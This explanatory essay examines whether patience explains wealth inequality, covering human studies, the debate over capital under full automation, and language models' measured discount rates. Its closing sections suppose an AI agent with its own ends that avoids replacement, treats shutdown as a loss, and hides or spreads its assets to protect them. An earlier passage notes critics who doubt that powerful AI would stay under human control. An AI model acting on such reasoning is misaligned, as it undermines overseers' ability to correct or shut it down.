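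Two later studies followed children into adulthood. Benjamin, Laibson, Mischel and colleagues (2020) contacted 113 of Mischel's original participants in their late forties and asked about their net worth, income, debts and education. How long they had waited as children barely predicted these outcomes (average correlation 0.02). A broader measure, which added questions about self-control at ages 17, 27 and 37, predicted them somewhat better (average correlation 0.19). *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with 702 people at age 26. A few minutes' wait for a marshmallow is probably a poor measure of lasting patience, and the results from the later self-control questions suggest that a better measure would predict more.

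### Whether poverty or schooling causes impatience

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested a short-run version of Irving Fisher's idea that poverty makes people impatient. They randomly assigned low-income Americans to receive a survey just before or just after payday. People who answered before payday were less willing to wait for money, but no less patient about when to do a tedious task. A shortage of cash therefore seems to have changed their choices about money without changing their general attitude to the future. Experiments that use money to measure patience may thus understate how patient poor people are.

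Epper and colleagues reply that the relationship between patience and wealth in Denmark was stable for 15 years, so temporary shortages cannot explain it. That is a good answer to the payday effect, but it does not rule out long-term poverty as an explanation.

Poor children may also have learned that promises are often broken. In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin had an adult either keep or break a promise to children about art materials before offering them the marshmallow. The children waited about 12 minutes on average if the adult had kept the promise, and about three if the adult had broken it. The broken promise seems to have raised the children's effective discount rate by making the second marshmallow less certain, without necessarily changing their ρ.

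Schooling may also affect patience. Alan and Ertac (2018), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, describe a programme in which randomly chosen Turkish primary school teachers taught their pupils to imagine their future selves. The pupils made more patient choices, and still did so almost three years later. If ordinary schooling has any such effect, it makes people both more patient and better paid, and a study that ignores education will overstate the effect of patience. But controlling for education may understate it, because patient children also choose to stay at school longer. The contribution of patience in Denmark could therefore lie anywhere between the first two rows of the table, or outside that range if other causes matter.

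### Patient countries and patient people

The largest study, *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022), uses the Global Preference Survey of 80,377 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked each person to choose five times between an imaginary payment today and a larger one in a year, adjusting the later payment after each answer. They scaled the sums to local incomes and told people to assume that prices would not rise. They also asked people to rate their willingness to wait from 0 to 10.

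Countries' average patience accounts for about 39% of the variation in their income per person, measured in logarithms. More patient countries also save more, have more capital per person and keep their children at school longer. But the relationship is far weaker between people in the same country:

| Units compared | Extra income that goes with one unit of patience | The same, within a single country |
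|---|---|---|
| Countries | About ten times the income | |
| Regions | About four times the income | 21% |
| Individuals | 40% | 6% |

One unit is a standard deviation of patience among all individuals in the survey. Average patience varies much less between countries, so a typical difference in it between two countries goes with a little over twice the income, compared with ten times for a full unit.

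Sunde and colleagues suggest that the differences are much smaller within countries because patient people make their neighbours richer. Where many people save and study, each worker has more machines and more skilled colleagues. In their model, the effect of this extra capital and skill on wages and returns roughly doubles the effect of patience. To match the rest of the gap, they have to assume that skilled workers also raise everybody else's productivity. Noise in people's answers also matters more for individuals than for national averages, but they calculate that it could explain the pattern alone only if asking the same person twice gave almost unrelated answers. Other studies find a correlation of nearly 0.6.

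Another explanation is that something about rich countries makes people patient, or makes them answer surveys as if they were. When Sunde and colleagues control for property rights and democracy, the effect of patience falls by more than half. It is unclear from the survey whether secure property raises incomes and also makes it sensible to wait for a payment, or whether patient populations build better institutions, in which case the smaller figure understates the importance of patience.

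Sunde and colleagues tested whether income itself makes people patient by looking at oil, which makes a country richer for reasons unrelated to its people's character. People in countries that produce more oil per person were no more patient than people elsewhere. This is useful evidence against the simplest kind of reverse causation, although governments often keep much of the oil money, and the test does not cover the effects of schools or courts. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022), a survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries, similarly found that poorer people did not discount the future significantly differently from richer people, though choices varied with national inequality and financial conditions.

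According to ECONtribute's *World Savings Day on October 30*, some of the economists behind the survey say the reasons some people are more patient than others "cannot be clearly determined". They mention education, political stability and habits that families pass down as possible reasons. Culture is particularly hard to account for, because whatever made a society patient, perhaps including its crop yields, may also have made it rich in other ways.

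The survey is also about income, whereas Ramsey's conjecture is about who owns capital. If the conjecture described the world economy, patient countries would gradually buy up the capital of impatient ones. Some patient countries, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands, own much more abroad than foreigners own in them. But the United States, which is also among the most patient countries in the survey, is the world's largest net debtor.

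### Unequal returns as a rival explanation

People may also become rich because their savings earn higher returns. Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and Pistaferri (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used twelve years of tax records for the whole population of Norway. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points a year more on their net worth than people at the 10th percentile. The differences in returns partly persisted over time, and they remained among people who held the same kind of asset.

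With log utility, gaps in returns and gaps in ρ can be compared point for point. Krusell and Smith needed a gap in ρ of about three points, and Carroll and colleagues needed about four. The measured gap in returns is several times as large, so at first sight returns look like the stronger explanation.

The 18-point gap overstates the importance of returns, however. People with little wealth often pay high interest on debts, which lowers their return on net worth but tells us little about why some rich people are richer than others. An earlier version of the Norwegian study found a gap of only about 3 points for financial wealth, which is close to the difference in patience that the models require. Wealth also causes some of the gap, because rich people can take more risk and get access to better investments. And a high return that lasts only a year or two is luck, whereas a low ρ favors accumulation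 every year.

The Danish study compares patience and investment returns as explanations for wealth in the same people. Allowing for share ownership, returns on shares and the interest rates people faced reduced the gap in wealth rank between the most and least patient from 11.1 places to 7.7. People who owned shares ranked 6.2 places higher than those who did not, while the return they earned made no significant difference. But the measure of returns excludes private businesses, the source of many of the largest fortunes, and luck strongly affects share returns over only seven years. The sample also contains few very rich people. Patience therefore seems to help explain differences in wealth between ordinary middle-aged Danes even when their returns are similar, but the study cannot show whether it matters more than returns among the very rich.

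Evidence on saving is mixed too. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (2019), Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik found that richer and poorer Norwegians save about the same share of their income, excluding rises in the value of their assets. If the rich were simply more patient, we would expect them to save a larger share. They do save much more when those rises are included, because they own houses and shares that go up in price and don't sell them to spend the gain. A patient owner would behave this way, but an impatient one might too if prices had risen only because interest rates had fallen, since the assets would bring in no more income than before.

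## Accumulation when machines can replace labour, the debate of 2025 and 2026

The evidence on patience and wealth comes from economies in which most people live mainly on wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, who made the modern case for patient philanthropy, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen if machines could do all the work. They argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would come to belong to people who are rich when the change happens, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the highest long-run growth.

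### Why scarce labour has kept capital's income down

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless a war, a tax or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines have always needed people to work them. A third hammer adds little to what a worker with two hands can produce, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise.

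How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other in production. In this invented economy, capital starts out with a third of output, and its owners then accumulate ten times as much of it per worker:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of output | Payment for each machine (before = 100) | Wages (before = 100) |
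|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2 | 204 |
| 1 | 33% | 22 | 215 |
| 2 | 61% | 54 | 172 |
| Infinite | 83% | 100 | 100 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, owners of capital reduce their own share of income by accumulating more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if it did, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. This seems right about the past, and even their critics mostly accept it.

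But scarce labour doesn't stop the most patient from owning the capital. In Becker's economy one household owns all of it, and scarce labour only limits capital's share of net income, which was 12.5% in the earlier example. If nearly all income went to capital, a family without capital would have almost no share of income.

### Growth when the return stops falling

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but their labour would not be necessary for production.

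The simplest model of an economy where machines can replace labour makes output proportional to capital, Y = AK, where A is a constant. Robots build more robots, and no other input is scarce. If every £100 of capital produces £15 a year and loses £5 to wear, the return is 10% a year no matter how much capital there is.

If the two groups of savers with log utility and a ρ of 1% and 3% earn a return of 10%, their wealth grows by 9% and 7% a year. The gap is still two percentage points, so the patient group still needs about 230 years to go from 1% of the wealth to half. By then the less patient group is about ten million times as rich as at the start. Unlike in Becker's economy, only people with a ρ above 10% get poorer.

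For the first century or so, starting wealth matters much more than a small difference in patience. If everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, wealth shares would stay where they were when automation arrived. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would then settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect such a high level because most of the capital that gains from automation is in firms. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mainly ordinary houses, which are of little use for automated production.

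From that starting point, they expect inequality to keep growing. Rich people tend to save more, and they can buy into private firms that small investors cannot reach. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, because nobody would have wages to save from. Trammell and Patel conclude that the earth will go to people who

- start out richest
- are most patient, or save as if they were
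- invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule for long-run growth
- can best commit themselves and their heirs to all this

If starting wealth matters this much, people who expect automation have a reason to save before it comes. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose later share of AI labour depends on how rich they are when AI arrives. When that share is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. All the households save more, but none gets ahead, so they give up consumption without gaining a larger share of AI labour. The model assumes that households share the beliefs of professional and amateur AI forecasters, though Maresca accepts that most households probably don't.

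### Why the EIS matters more than patience at high returns

Under log utility, a higher return speeds up everybody equally. This changes when savers differ in their EIS, because wealth that grows without wages grows at EIS × (r − ρ):

| Saver | Growth at a 5% return | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ of 1%, EIS of 1 | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| ρ of 3%, EIS of 1 | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| ρ of 1%, EIS of 0.5 | 2% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
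| ρ of 3%, EIS of 0.5 | 1% | 3.5% | 8.5% |

At a return of 20%, wealth grows by 19% a year for a saver with a ρ of 1% and an EIS of 1, and by 8.5% for a saver with a ρ of 3% and an EIS of 0.5. The difference in patience explains only one or two percentage points of this gap, and the difference in EIS explains the rest.

Less patient people can even end up with most of the wealth. The wealth of a group with a ρ of 3% and an EIS of 1 grows 7.5 percentage points a year faster than that of a group with a ρ of 1% and an EIS of 0.5, so the less patient group could go from 1% of the wealth to half in about 61 years. Diminishing returns would eventually undo this, but if the return never falls, the most patient end up with a vanishing share.

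Extra consumption loses value faster for a saver with a low EIS. Someone who consumes twice as much values one more pound half as highly under log utility, but only a quarter as highly with an EIS of 0.5. A saver with an EIS of 0.5 therefore has little reason to save for a future in which he expects to be enormously rich. At a 20% return and a ρ of 1%, he spends 10.5% of his wealth every year, while an equally patient saver with log utility spends 1%.

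Trammell makes a closely related point in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a podcast from June 2026. He argues that somebody who never tires of what capital can provide will save more than somebody who does, and in the long run will own most of the wealth. Such a person might want to explore the universe or spread a religion. Trammell, speaking as a utilitarian, adds that one could go on creating happy beings almost without limit. In his view, liking human company doesn't have the same effect on saving. If two people tire equally quickly of what machines make, they should save about the same, even if one of them also likes having a human therapist.

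Some people may also enjoy owning things for their own sake. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models capitalists with log utility who get extra wellbeing from wealth itself. Their Euler equation becomes

growth rate of consumption = r − ρ + θc

where c is their consumption and θ measures how much they like being wealthy. Once θc reaches two percentage points, a capitalist with a ρ of 3% saves like one with a ρ of 1%. As she gets richer, c rises and she behaves as if she were more patient still, whereas Epstein assumed that people grow less patient.

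Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubts that many people are like this. He says on the podcast that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and that the great industrialists went on to build libraries. Patel replies that a few exceptions would be enough, since their wealth would outgrow everybody else's. Imas doesn't dispute this. Trammell adds that such people already exist, but that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. That is a plausible reading of history, but it also means that the argument holds only if heirs and trustees preserve fortunes better than they have so far.

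### Diminishing returns and obsolete machines

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that Trammell and Patel jump from "machines can easily replace workers" to "labour earns nothing". Capital's share of income could rise a long way and then stop. It can approach 100% through accumulation only if the return on capital stays high enough to reward further saving, however much capital has accumulated.

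An invented example shows how demanding the condition for endless accumulation is. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital's share of income starts at 33%, and machines initially earn 12% a year before depreciation. Depreciation is 5% a year, and the most patient owner has a ρ of 2%. She accumulates until machines earn 7%, the sum of depreciation and ρ. By then capital per worker has grown about sevenfold, and capital's share has risen to 57%. She would accumulate for ever only if machines initially earned more than 21%.

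Faster progress may not help capital accumulate, because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. Owners with a discount rate (ρ) of 3% would then need machines to earn 33% a year before depreciation.

Trammell gives another reason to doubt that returns would be high by every measure. Suppose each robot can build one more robot in a year, but the price of a robot, in concert tickets, halves over that year. The return is then 100% measured in robots but zero measured in concert tickets.

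Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies to Albrecht that it makes little sense to ask how easily machines replace workers once machines have replaced them all. This is a fair defence of the original premise, but it doesn't address shortages of things other than labour. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, but think it would presumably reach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. In Caballero's model, AI capital holds the return constant only until firms run out of data, power or the ability to absorb more machines.

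Limits like these matter a great deal because patience raises a group's share of wealth only slowly. At a 10% return, the economy would have to grow more than ten-million-fold before the patient group in the example owned half of it, and it would very likely run short of land, energy or materials first. Returns would then fall, as they do in Becker's economy. The period of high returns might therefore favour people who started rich or had a high EIS, and patience might determine who owns the most only after that period ends.

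Albrecht's objection is strong against the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but much weaker as an argument that ownership would stay widely spread. Diminishing returns push less patient people out of owning capital, and if workers also earned almost nothing by then, those people could not rely on wages instead.

### Demand for human services

Labour might keep a large share of income even if machines could do every job, because people sometimes want a human to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls the part of the economy that meets this demand the "relational sector". One example is a doctor who gives a diagnosis in person after software has done the rest of the work. If people soon tire of what machines make, they will spend most of their money on such services.

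Imas describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a human artist than for a unique one by an AI. When told there were 500 copies, people bid much less for the human's print but the same for the AI's. This suggests that buyers value a connection with the artist, though one experiment on art is weak evidence of how people would spend most of their income.

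Trammell's main reply is that machines also keep producing new kinds of goods. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending because people found other things to buy, though a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that automation would give everyone all the yogurt, yurts and horse-like transport they wanted, leaving them to spend the rest of their income on singers. Computing is evidence against this reply, because the share of income spent on it was falling, at least until recently, while the number of transistors grew perhaps a trillionfold. Imas says that economists don't have the data about demand to settle the question.

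A falling share for labour also need not mean falling wages. In Caballero's model, if workers receive two thirds of output and AI then does nine times as much work as they do, with ordinary machinery expanding in proportion, output grows tenfold and wages stay the same. The workers' share therefore falls to about 7%. In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell stresses the same distinction. He thinks workers could still earn good wages by specialising in what they do relatively well, but that a labour share near zero would concentrate influence over the future.

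Labour's share of income also depends on which savers end up with most of the wealth, because their spending determines what the economy produces. If those savers always wanted more machines, they would buy machines rather than more concerts, however much everyone else liked singers.

### Whether the owners would keep what they own

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks the premises are absurd. Trammell and Patel must assume that people survive, that people rather than AI systems own most of the capital, and that everyone respects property rights at any scale, including ownership of galaxies. He finds this last assumption especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth. Ben Thompson, who wrote Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, is also sceptical. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI that powerful seems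 unlikely to remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

Trammell and Patel say that they are only exploring what follows if Piketty's model comes true. They also discuss whether people without economic value could keep political power. They suggest that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI could spread the means of destruction widely. Mowshowitz sides with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people to lose this kind of leverage as well. This loss seems likely if machines guard the capital, since a biological weapon would mostly threaten other people rather than the machines.

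Doubt about whether property rights will last is more serious for patience than for starting wealth. Someone who is rich when automation begins gains at once, but a small advantage in patience pays off only if the same property rights last for centuries, through changes larger than any the Templars or Thellusson's trustees faced.

### Taxing capital that can move

If property rights do last, Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A flat tax would not be enough, for the same reasons as in other economies. The economist Tom Holden has argued for taxing consumption instead, on the grounds that inequality in consumption is what matters and that a capital tax hurts investment. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone would not discourage saving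 when output is proportional to capital. But they point out that wealth would still eventually become completely concentrated, and worry about the power that comes with it.

The growth formula shows how progressive the tax would have to be. At a 10% return, a 20% tax on the capital income of the group with a ρ of 1% would slow its growth to that of the untaxed group with a ρ of 3%. At a 20% return, slowing the fastest-growing saver in the EIS table to the pace of the slowest would take a tax rate of 52.5%.

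Albrecht argues that workers would bear such a tax through lower wages, as in the earlier example of Becker's economy. This is a good argument for the decades when labour still matters. Once labour earns nothing, though, there are no wages left to cut, and the tax slows growth instead. At a 10% return, a 20% tax on everyone's capital income takes two points off the growth of a saver with log utility, which leaves her about 63% poorer after 50 years than she would have been without it. Trammell and Patel admit that capital taxes would do more damage than they do today but still recommend them. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in luxury. That is probably true in such a rich economy, but it is a different aim from limiting inequality.

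Capital could also escape taxes by moving abroad. Robots don't need skilled workers nearby, so their owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. Higher returns make the move faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. He would have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country as in the other after around a decade at a 5% return, about two years at 20%, and less than a year at 100%. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Mowshowitz is less worried about this, because governments can impose capital controls and put pressure on weaker countries, but he doubts that voters would still have any influence over those governments.

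Trammell and Patel consider several other policies:

- A tax on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so the tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Mowshowitz replies that in such a future the rich might not die. A perpetual trust wouldn't either.
- A minimum rate of spending. At any return, a rule that everyone must spend 3% of their wealth a year would make the saver with log utility and a ρ of 1% behave like the one with a ρ of 3%. But the rich could count research and other near-investments as spending, or, as Mowshowitz fears, waste resources on a huge scale to comply. American foundations already have to spend 5% a year, which would hardly slow one that earned 20%.
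- A tax on land and other natural resources. Owners cannot move land abroad, but the tax cannot raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of income today.

Imas discusses giving everyone a share of the capital, which he thinks would leave people less dependent on whoever is in power than a monthly payment would. It is hard to know which firms' shares to hand out. Equal shares would also become unequal over time. If ρ were 1% for half the population and 3% for the other half, with log utility and no further redistribution, the patient half would own 73% of the capital after 50 years.

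If governments managed to cap inequality permanently, Trammell and Patel think the future could belong to the people with the most children. Having a large family would no longer leave each child much poorer, so having children would again matter more than saving, as it does in models of natural selection.

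## What the theory implies for AI agents with different discount rates, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent could in principle be the long-lived saver in the economic models, because it need not grow old or leave its money to children. How much it would save depends partly on how it discounts the future, which researchers have begun to study by asking language models to choose between money now and money later.

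### Interest rates implied by the models' choices

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the later sum in small steps and asked every question 20 times, switching the order of the options halfway through. They then estimated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. A model with a rate of 5% would take the $100 rather than wait a year for $104, but would wait for $106.

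The overall rates ran from 3.8% to 11.4%. These are six of the models:

| Model | All waits together | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

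Newer models tended to choose more consistently. Giving the user one of 36 names barely affected the six models tested this way.

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied much higher discount rates to a one-month wait than to a five-year wait. Hyperbolic discounting would produce this pattern. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward at 1/(1 + kt) of its full amount, where t is the wait and k measures impatience, so each extra year of waiting matters less than the one before. Such an agent may abandon its plans as time passes, which is why Ramsey insisted on a constant discount rate, ρ. A hyperbolic curve also fits GPT-4o's choices closely in other tests. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus used nearly the same rate for every wait, so hyperbolic discounting is not a general feature of large models.

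Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be allowing for the trouble of waiting, which matters more when the reward for waiting is small. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once turned down $105 in a month because the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and the extra $5 was not worth the trouble. These reasons support a high effective discount rate but are not evidence about ρ.

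### Other tests, other rates

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports how models answered a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices, which measures the discount rate k per day. The models scored between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. Even a k of 0.0016 means that $100 now is worth as much as $158 in a year. For the human controls, $100 now is worth as much as about $575 in a year.

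The models seem far more patient than people on this questionnaire, but far less patient than in the study by Fish and colleagues. A Claude model and a Gemini model both scored 0.0016, which implies a rate of 58% for a one-year wait, several times the rate in that study. The questionnaire uses small sums and waits of no more than about six months, so both results may accurately describe how the models answer, but they cannot both measure one constant ρ.

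Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried a second method on two of Alibaba's small Qwen models. They raised the later payment until the model chose it, or until it reached 20 times the immediate payment. Where they found a switching point, the average k was between 0.04 and 0.09, well above the human figure. When they asked the smaller model to explain its reasoning before choosing, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money could be useful for "immediate needs".

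They also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose the later payment in either order, but any yearly discount rate below about 18% would lead to that choice.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that most of the models they tested did not discount consistently. The researchers varied the length of the wait and the size of the reward for waiting. A consistent discounter needs a larger reward for a longer wait, but one Qwen model needed a smaller one. A larger Qwen model came closest to what theory predicts, though the discount rate implied by its choices changed when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

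Tak and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small, so their result does not contradict the more consistent choices that Fish and colleagues found. Recent large models probably apply a fairly steady discount rate to simple questions about money.

### Why an answer for a user is weak evidence about saving

The models in *EconEvals* chose for somebody else, as a bank clerk does when she recommends a five-year bond to a customer. They saved nothing themselves, and their choices did not affect what they could do later.

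The models' discount rates may also reflect information about market interest rates. High-yield savings accounts and short-term government bonds in the United States paid roughly 4% to 5% for much of 2024 and 2025. Someone who could earn 5% elsewhere should take $100 now over $103 in a year, whether their own ρ is 0.1% or 3%. Most of the models gave answers close to this, as a sensible adviser would.

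The rates are also easy to change. Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models that the user wanted a particular yearly rate, from 1% to 20%, and every model then chose correctly at least 94% of the time. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, k rose by a factor of about 1.6 on the standard questionnaire. A saver whose ρ changed with one sentence of instructions would not stay long on any path in Ramsey's or Becker's model.

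Although the questionnaire asked the models for their own choices, the Qwen model that cited "immediate needs" was probably repeating reasons that people give, since it had no expenses of its own. A better test would let an agent keep a budget across many tasks and measure whether it gave up something it could use now to have more later.

The defaults could still affect how much wealth people accumulate. If a user lets an AI agent choose between $100 now and $150 in five years, GPT-5 mini would usually wait and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would usually take the $100.

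### What an AI agent would need in order to accumulate

The saver in the theorems owns capital, wants something that capital can buy later, and keeps the same discount rate ρ throughout. If it lends money, it also needs borrowers who have to repay. AI systems in late 2026 meet hardly any of these conditions.

No major legal system seems to let an AI system own property in its own name. Software can hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but whoever runs the computer can usually copy the key or switch the software off. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software might control a limited liability company with no human members. Such a company could own property, but courts have hardly tested the idea. More often, AI systems exercise rights that belong to other people. Fish and colleagues cite a report that JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI to make shareholder voting decisions,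 though the AI will not receive the dividends.

To benefit from accumulating capital, an agent also needs ends of its own. A language model that manages a budget for a user has no use for the money left over when the task is finished. An AI system might acquire long-term ends, by design or by accident, and many different ends of this kind would give it a reason to accumulate capital. Its answers to questions about receiving $100 now or more later do not show whether it has any such ends.

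Even an agent with such goals would need successors that shared them, or a way to avoid being replaced. Measured discount rates have not stayed consistent from one model to the next. Anthropic's fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus about a year later, while Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in about five months.

In the earlier example, a patient tenth of families ended up with 85% of the wealth if 90% of heirs copied their parent's patience. Heirs take over about every thirty years. If the owners were instead AI agents that developers replaced every year, and 90% of replacements copied the old agent's patience, the patient tenth would end up with only about 12%. For the patient tenth to reach 85%, all but about one in 300 replacements would have to copy the old agent's patience.

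Copying software exactly is much easier than raising a child with the right attitude to money, so an old agent could in theory keep running unchanged for centuries, but developers soon withdraw old models. Fish and colleagues could not run one of their tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro because the model was no longer available.

American law has long allowed software to make contracts, but those contracts bind the people or firms that use the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. An AI agent that lent money could not sue a borrower who refused to repay. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. These rights would also remove two of the main obstacles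 to AI systems accumulating capital.

AI might affect accumulation sooner by managing human fortunes than by owning its own. Thellusson's trust lost much of its growth to lawyers and upkeep, and Trammell blames heirs and foundations for spending other fortunes. An AI manager that kept following the founder's instructions at low cost could reduce both problems. The fortune would still need a legal owner, and any laws against long accumulation would still apply.

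### What selects among AI agents and AI-run firms

Patel made the point to Imas that the wealth of people who never stop accumulating would outgrow everybody else's. The same applies to AI agents and AI-run firms. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year, but the first reinvests all its profits and the second pays out half. After 50 years, the first has about ten times as much capital as the second. Firms that reinvest could come to dominate without anyone planning it, even if they were rare at the start.

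Patel also describes a machine economy as a closed loop. People sometimes want a human barista, but firms run by machines would have no such preference, so they could buy everything from one another. Trammell points out that no product is yet fully automated if we count everything that went into making it. For computers and electronics made in the United States, capital's share along the whole supply chain has stayed at around 50%. An AI-run firm that tried to expand today would still depend on many workers.

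A firm's growth also differs from the growth of its owners' wealth. If shareholders of a firm that pays dividends invest them elsewhere at 10%, they end up as rich as shareholders of the firm that reinvests its profits. Reinvestment by a firm changes who owns capital only if shareholders spend the dividends they receive, or if the firm has no owner who can demand dividends.

A more basic reason to doubt that this kind of selection applies to AI systems yet is that developers decide which models to train and keep running, and customers decide which ones to pay for. A model runs on more computers when more people use it, whether or not it is good at saving. This process gives no particular advantage to a low ρ, and it probably favours models that adopt whatever discount rate the customer asks for.

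Developers may also be able to set an agent's discount rate directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small Qwen model while it was answering, which multiplied its odds of choosing long-term options by about 3.4. Stronger changes made its writing worse.

Wealth could still influence selection through customers, because people whose AI agents invest well will have more money to spend on AI agents. But customers are likely to judge an agent by a few years of results. Someone who spends two percentage points less of their wealth each year will be only about 10% richer after five years, a difference that market luck could easily hide. Customers would probably notice which agents earned high returns long before they noticed which were patient.

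That would change if AI agents could pay for their computing out of their own assets, because richer agents could then run more copies of themselves. They would face a choice like that of lineages in Hansson and Stuart's model, where saving too much leaves less to spend on offspring.

### A patient agent that may lose everything

Suppose an AI agent does own capital and has log utility and a ρ of only 0.1%, but faces a 5% chance each year that its developer or a government will take everything it has. A competing owner has a ρ of 3% and faces no such risk. The AI agent's effective discount rate is 5.1%, so it spends 5.1% of its wealth a year, while the competing owner spends only 3%.

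The next table varies the risk, with a return of 5%. The secure owner's wealth grows by 2% a year in every row.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Share of wealth the AI agent spends each year | Growth of its wealth while it lasts | Average growth for a large group of such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5.1% | −0.1% | −5.1% |

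At a 5% annual risk, the AI agent falls behind even if it survives, and it has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. The combined wealth of a large group of such agents grows 7.1 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the secure owners, because the agents spend more and also suffer losses. If these agents began with 99% of all wealth, and the wealth they lost went to neither side, the secure owners would hold half of the remaining total after about 65 years.

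The AI agents stay ahead as a group only if the risk is below about 1.45% a year. Reducing their ρ from 0.1% to zero would raise that limit only to 1.5%. An agent this patient gains far more from security than from further patience, so it has a strong reason to protect its assets, perhaps by hiding them or spreading them across several countries.

The agent's goals determine what counts as a loss. If its developer shut it down but a successor with the same goals kept the assets, the agent would have no reason to spend faster. If the successor had different goals, shutdown would be as bad for the agent's plans as confiscation.

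### Bargaining and cheap commitment

Now suppose the AI agent and the secure owner bargain over the profits of a joint project. In Rubinstein's model with quick offers, they agree on the split at which a short delay would cost both sides the same. Without any risk, the AI agent would get 97%. With a 5% yearly risk that the agent disappears, its share depends on what would happen to the other side:

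| What the secure owner gets if the AI agent disappears during the talks | AI agent's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the project ends | 61% |
| The same share as before, from a replacement agent | 37% |
| The whole profit | 23% |

The AI agent does best when it is hard to replace, because delay could then hurt the secure owner too. In the last row, the secure owner has a reason to get rid of the agent, for example by persuading its developer to shut it down.

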